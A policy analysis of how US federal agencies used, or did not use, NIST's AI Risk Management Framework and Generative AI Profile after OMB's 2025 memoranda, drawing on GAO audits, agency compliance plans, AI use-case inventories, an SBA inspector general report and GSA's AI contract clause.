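The White House published its AI Action Plan on the day Trump signed Executive Order 14319. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a web edition with later notes, the plan tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The task applies to the AI RMF, not the Profile, but the Profile covers the same subjects at greater length. Misinformation is central to its Information Integrity risk, and its Environmental Impacts and Harmful Bias or Homogenization risks touch on the other two.

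A revised AI RMF could also break agency policies' references to the Profile. If NIST deletes or renumbers subcategories, the Profile's action IDs will no longer match, and policies that cite them will point to the wrong place or to nothing. To prevent this, NIST would have to update the Profile or publish a table linking the old numbers to the new. GOVERN 3, whose heading begins with workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, is one candidate for rewriting.

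NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March slide deck, lists the revision among the agency's tasks under the Action Plan. In August, more than a year after the plan was released, NIST still described the revised version as in progress.

NIST has meanwhile left the Profile in place. In October 2025 it was still publishing the Profile with an abstract that traces it to Biden's revoked order. In June 2026 NIST's main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the Profile, with no newer version. NIST also announced there that it had released a concept note in April for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure. This new work suggests that NIST does not intend to abandon the AI RMF.

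On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and "AI" with "SI". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. By the following day, NIST had retitled its general topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, but the AI Risk Management Framework kept its name on that page. In early December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used "AI". The new terms do not change the Profile's status, but anyone searching agency documents for references to it now has to allow for both sets of terms.

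### Two readings of OMB's silence

One reading is that OMB cut the link between its memoranda and NIST's guidance. The edited passage in M-25-21 is good evidence for this, as is the memorandum's general direction. OMB told agencies to write risk management policies with "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use, and an agency that adopted all 212 of the Profile's actions would struggle to defend that as a minimum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", who were no longer to oversee "layers of bureaucracy". In M-26-04, OMB discussed false output from language models but did not cite the detailed suggestions NIST had already published on the subject.

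The other reading is that OMB left agencies free to use the AI RMF under their own policies. In M-25-21, OMB encourages agencies to develop their own practices and to continue with their existing AI principles and guidelines so long as these do not conflict with the memorandum. It also tells them to reuse existing governance tools and processes whenever possible. An agency that had built its reviews around the AI RMF in 2024 could cite these passages as a reason to continue. NIST apparently also thought agencies could still use its framework. In slides for a 2026 summit of the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff reported that NIST was working closely with the council of Chief AI Officers and planned further guidance to help agencies use the AI RMF to implement OMB's guidance.

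The two readings are compatible, because the first concerns what OMB recommends and the second what it allows. OMB withdrew only a recommendation, so agencies' legal duties toward NIST's guidance hardly changed. In practice, though, an official who wanted to spend staff time on the Profile could no longer cite OMB's recommendation in support, and might have to explain why the extra work was necessary. NIST's planned guidance could make that easier, but the plan doesn't show that any agency has used the framework.

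In 2024, an agency might have cited NIST's work simply to echo OMB. OMB's 2025 memoranda did not prompt agencies to cite the Profile, so if an agency added a citation after April 2025, it is more likely that someone there found the Profile useful.

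## What agencies did: policies, inventories and contracts

Some agencies have used the Profile, but there is little evidence of what they did with it. The State Department cited it in a 2024 compliance plan, and congressional auditors reported in 2025 that agencies used the AI RMF and the Profile to guide their policies. Neither case shows an agency requiring its staff or vendors to carry out the Profile's suggested actions. OMB does not ask about NIST's guidance in its inventory instructions. GSA cited the AI RMF but not the Profile in a draft contract clause.

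### What agencies told auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied twelve agencies between June 2024 and July 2025. Its auditors interviewed officials and reviewed each agency's documents on managing generative AI. The resulting report, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), lists the sources that agencies reported using for their policies and practices, starting with "NIST AI RMF and Generative AI Profile."

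This is the broadest evidence that agencies used the Profile, but it is not specific to the Profile. GAO treated the two NIST documents as one item and described only the AI RMF, so some of the agencies may have used the AI RMF alone. GAO named the Department of Energy and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) as users of its own accountability framework, but it did not name any user of NIST's documents. The agencies' answers were also self-reported. M-24-10, which encouraged agencies to use the AI RMF, was still in force for most of the audit, so the answers are weak evidence of what agencies did after OMB dropped that encouragement in April 2025.

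The agencies had problems that the Profile addresses. Officials at five of them told GAO that generative AI can produce biased output or hallucinations, and six agencies had trouble keeping their policies on appropriate use up to date. All the agencies except OPM reported having specific guidelines on appropriate use. But the Department of Defense, the Department of the Interior and the National Science Foundation said they manage the risks of generative AI the same way they manage those of other AI. An agency that takes this approach has more use for the AI RMF than for a separate profile on generative AI.

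### Compliance plans and generative AI policies

Agencies' first compliance plans were due in late September 2024, two months after NIST released the final Profile. Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* quotes a State Department passage on removing barriers to responsible AI use. In it, State said it had identified "barriers to responsible GenAI listed in NIST AI 600-1", including data privacy, confabulation, harmful bias and homogenization, and human-AI configuration.

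State Department staff had probably read the final Profile, because they used its label for bias rather than the draft's. They treated the Profile as a list of risks. The passage does not commit anyone at the department to any of the Profile's 212 actions.

M-25-21 required agencies to publish their next round of plans by September 30, 2025. Soon afterward, FedScoop found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies, but neither document for nine of the roughly two dozen large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act. Treasury wrote in its plan that it "continues to align with NIST frameworks". That phrase could refer to the AI RMF and the Profile, but it could also refer to NIST's security guidelines, which agencies must follow anyway. The security reading is plausible because the same passage mentions a pilot environment certified under federal information security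 law.

The evidence varies across these eight agencies, which are a sample rather than a survey of the whole government. An agency with the entry "None established" may still cite or use NIST's guidance elsewhere.

| Agency | Policy or plan | Link to the AI RMF or the Profile |
|---|---|---|
| State | Compliance plan under M-24-10 | Mentions the Profile as a source of barriers to responsible use |
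| Treasury | Compliance plan under M-25-21 | Mentions alignment with "NIST frameworks" |
| Energy | Reference guide on generative AI | Overlap in subject: hallucinations, deepfakes and intellectual property |
| Homeland Security | Policy on commercial generative AI tools, October 2023 | Too early for the Profile, which NIST first released in draft six months later |
| Defense | Guidelines on generative AI, July 12, 2024 | Two weeks too early for the final Profile |
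| GSA | Directive on all AI, which replaced a policy on generative AI | None established |
| OPM | Compliance plan with staged development of AI | None established |
| Veterans Affairs | Ban on using sensitive data with public generative AI services | None established |

The State Department's plan is the only one in the sample known to mention the Profile. There is no evidence that any of the eight agencies requires staff to apply the Profile or has matched its own rules to the Profile's action IDs.

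Timing explains part of this. Homeland Security and Defense needed rules as soon as their staff began using chatbots and could not wait for NIST's Profile, so they could have cited it only in a later revision. GSA also started with a policy on generative AI alone. According to its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, directive 2185.1A replaced that policy and covers AI governance more broadly.

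The way agencies write these plans may explain some of the rest. In the National Archives' plan, *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, Shakir (2025) promised to drive innovation and strengthen governance, the first two themes in the memorandum's title. An official who works through OMB's topics has no particular reason to name a framework that OMB left out, even if colleagues use it regularly.

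A practice that matches the Profile also does not prove that an agency used it. OPM moves its AI projects through five stages, from sandbox to decommissioning, with entry and exit criteria for each. This fits the Profile's suggestion that organizations set minimum thresholds before they approve a launch (GV-1.3-002). But software teams used such checkpoints long before NIST wrote about generative AI, and OPM may have just continued an existing practice.

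GSA's AI strategy (Whitman, 2025) puts USAi, a general chatbot that gives every GSA employee access to generative AI, in the first of three tiers of AI use. The strategy calls for closer oversight of high-impact and rights-sensitive uses but leaves everyday drafting and searching to the agency's general AI policy. If GSA wanted staff to check the chatbot's citations, that policy would be the natural place to require it.

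### What OMB asks in the inventories

OMB tells agencies each year what to report about their AI uses. Neither OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) nor its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has a field for the AI RMF or the Profile. OMB does not appear to have published 2026 instructions by early December 2026.

Agencies would be most likely to mention the Profile when answering one open-ended question. In 2024 OMB asked them to name the key risks of a use case and explain how they had identified those risks. In 2025 it asked the same about "potential impacts". An agency that had worked through NIST's twelve risks could say so there. But in 2024 OMB asked only agencies with rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, and in 2025 it asked only about fully deployed high-impact AI. Most of the other questions on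 risk are multiple choice, such as whether the agency has tested the system, had it independently reviewed and trained its operators.

Agencies report the least detail about their most common uses of generative AI. For 2025, OMB listed twenty everyday uses of commercial AI that an agency could report collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing long reports and generating code. The agency only had to certify that it used AI for these purposes, unless a particular use was high-impact. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

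### How many uses agencies report

The consolidated inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 AI use cases, excluding those of the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. FedScoop reported that the 2024 inventory began with about 1,700 and grew to 2,133 as late entries arrived. GAO counted generative AI use cases separately, but only at eleven agencies for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Agencies | All use cases | Generative AI | Most consequential uses |
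|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Eleven in GAO's study | 571 | 32 | No figure |
| 2024 | The same eleven | 1,110 | 282 | No figure |
| 2024 | Governmentwide | 2,133 | No figure | About 16% rights-impacting or safety-impacting |
| 2025 | Governmentwide | About 3,600 | No figure | 12% high-impact |

The number of generative AI uses at the eleven agencies grew almost ninefold in a year, to 282 in 2024, although more than half were still being planned, bought or developed. About 61% supported internal work such as writing and finding information. Few of these internal uses would have met OMB's definitions of rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, so agencies would rarely have had to answer the questions on risk for them.

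The number of uses in the most consequential categories probably rose from about 340 in 2024 to about 430 in 2025, though their share of all uses fell. Agencies also decided that 110 of the uses they listed were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She considers that test extremely narrow. Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the test could confuse some officials and offer others a loophole. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

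These totals depend heavily on what agencies think they have to report. NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses to 425 in a year, mostly because it began including research projects. GAO found duplicate entries and empty fields in the 2023 and 2024 inventories. It had to identify generative AI uses from their names and descriptions, then asked agencies to check the results. Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so its figures are GAO's own count. The 2025 form has a question on "AI Classification", which may make generative AI easier to count.

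For high-impact AI, an inventory entry records whether the agency says it took the steps OMB requires, but rarely how it chose its methods. For example, a benefits agency could truthfully report that it tested a chatbot before launch whether its staff checked every regulation the chatbot cited, as NIST suggests in MS-2.5-003, or measured only how quickly it replied. If the agency has decided that the chatbot is not high-impact, it does not have to report whether it tested the chatbot.

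Agencies can publish more detail than the minimum, but they can also drop it later. Friedler pointed out that Veterans Affairs described in its 2024 inventory how it managed risks and protected veterans, but gave less information in 2025. The department may still take the same precautions, but outsiders have less information about them.

### Audits of compliance

In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on federal AI requirements, including that 15 of them correct their inventories. Nine of those 15 were also in GAO's 2025 study, and none of the nine had fully carried out the recommendation by July 2025. Of the 14 bodies that received a draft of the 2025 study, ten had no comments, three sent technical corrections, and OMB did not respond.

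The Small Business Administration (SBA) was further behind. Its inspector general reported in September 2026 that SBA had no generative AI policy, nine months after OMB's deadline for one. According to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026), the agency also had no final AI strategy and had not convened its AI governance board, although it was already running several AI pilots. It had published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late, and in May GAO criticized the agency for not consistently following reporting requirements.

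One pilot, missing from that inventory, used a model to look for signs of fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The inspector general considered it high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. If the managers are right, OMB's minimum practices do not apply to the pilot. A flag might well lead to an investigation, so the inspector general has the better case if investigators rely mainly on the model to decide whom to pursue.

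The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which included writing a generative AI policy with safeguards and finding a better way to identify high-impact uses. Douglas Robertson, the agency's deputy chief information officer, acknowledged that it had not met every OMB requirement and wrote that it was "actively working" on governance and risk management. Managers said they had spent the past year improving the agency's computer systems and networks, which they saw as groundwork for more advanced tools. The inspector general will close the recommendations only after seeing evidence that the SBA has carried them out.

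The inspector general measured the SBA against OMB's requirements, which do not include using the Profile, so an agency could ignore the Profile and still pass such an audit. The SBA could also use the Profile to draft its missing policy, since OMB asks for "adequate safeguards" without specifying them. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) found privacy gaps in OMB's guidance on AI, and a panel of experts warned GAO that AI can expose sensitive information in raw data. Data privacy is one of the Profile's twelve risks, so agencies may find suggestions there while they wait for OMB.

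### GSA's contract clause

More than half of the twelve agencies in GAO's 2025 study mainly buy generative AI instead of building it. GSA has tried to standardize the terms of those purchases, which matter as much as internal policies. It released a draft clause in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final text in the autumn.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have placed a limited obligation on vendors based on NIST's framework. If the government asked, they would have had to provide "system documentation consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines", along with other records. GSA did not name the Profile. Vendors would have had to provide only existing commercial documents, so they would not have had to run new tests. It is unclear what would have counted as consistent, because NIST wrote the framework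 as a set of outcomes, not a documentation standard.

Another term in the March draft would have done more to address confabulation. It would have required systems that retrieved material to compose an answer to give full source attribution, with direct links and relevant excerpts. An employee who doubted a regulation cited by the department's chatbot could then have followed the link. The requirement is close to the Profile's advice on verifying sources and citations, but GSA may have arrived at it independently.

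Vendors objected to much of the draft. In June, GSA proposed a revised version for public comment, which was still not binding. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the revision protected trade secrets from the documentation requirements and gave vendors notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA could terminate a contract for cause. Because GSA rewrote the documentation terms, the March reference to the AI RMF is not reliable evidence of what vendors must provide now.

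GSA then put the clause into force without waiting for formal rulemaking by using a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation across a whole category of contracts. The deviation took effect on October 19, 2026, and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. In an April version of its memo on deviations, before it added the AI clause, GSA (2026) told purchasing staff they "must follow" deviation text in place of the regulation.

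The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, a chatbot or a similar product that handles government data. It generally does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of such tools. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to add the clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, the set of long-term contracts through which many agencies buy commercial products. The clause would then apply well beyond GSA's own offices.

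The final clause cites one NIST document, the security catalog SP 800-53, in its definition of an open-source component. That citation concerns how to classify software and doesn't address confabulation or the other risks in the Profile.

To limit false output, GSA requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritize accuracy and indicate uncertainty. Vendors also have seven days to report any material change that makes a model's output less truthful. The government may run its own automated tests for truthfulness, bias and safety, and may suspend use of the model at any time. GSA told Will that it had revised the clause to reduce duplicated work for vendors and clarify their obligations.

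A department that buys a chatbot under GSA's clause can therefore test it for invented citations and switch it off if it performs poorly. The department could use the Profile to decide what to test, or cite the Profile in a particular solicitation. The clause does not show how many agencies have done either.
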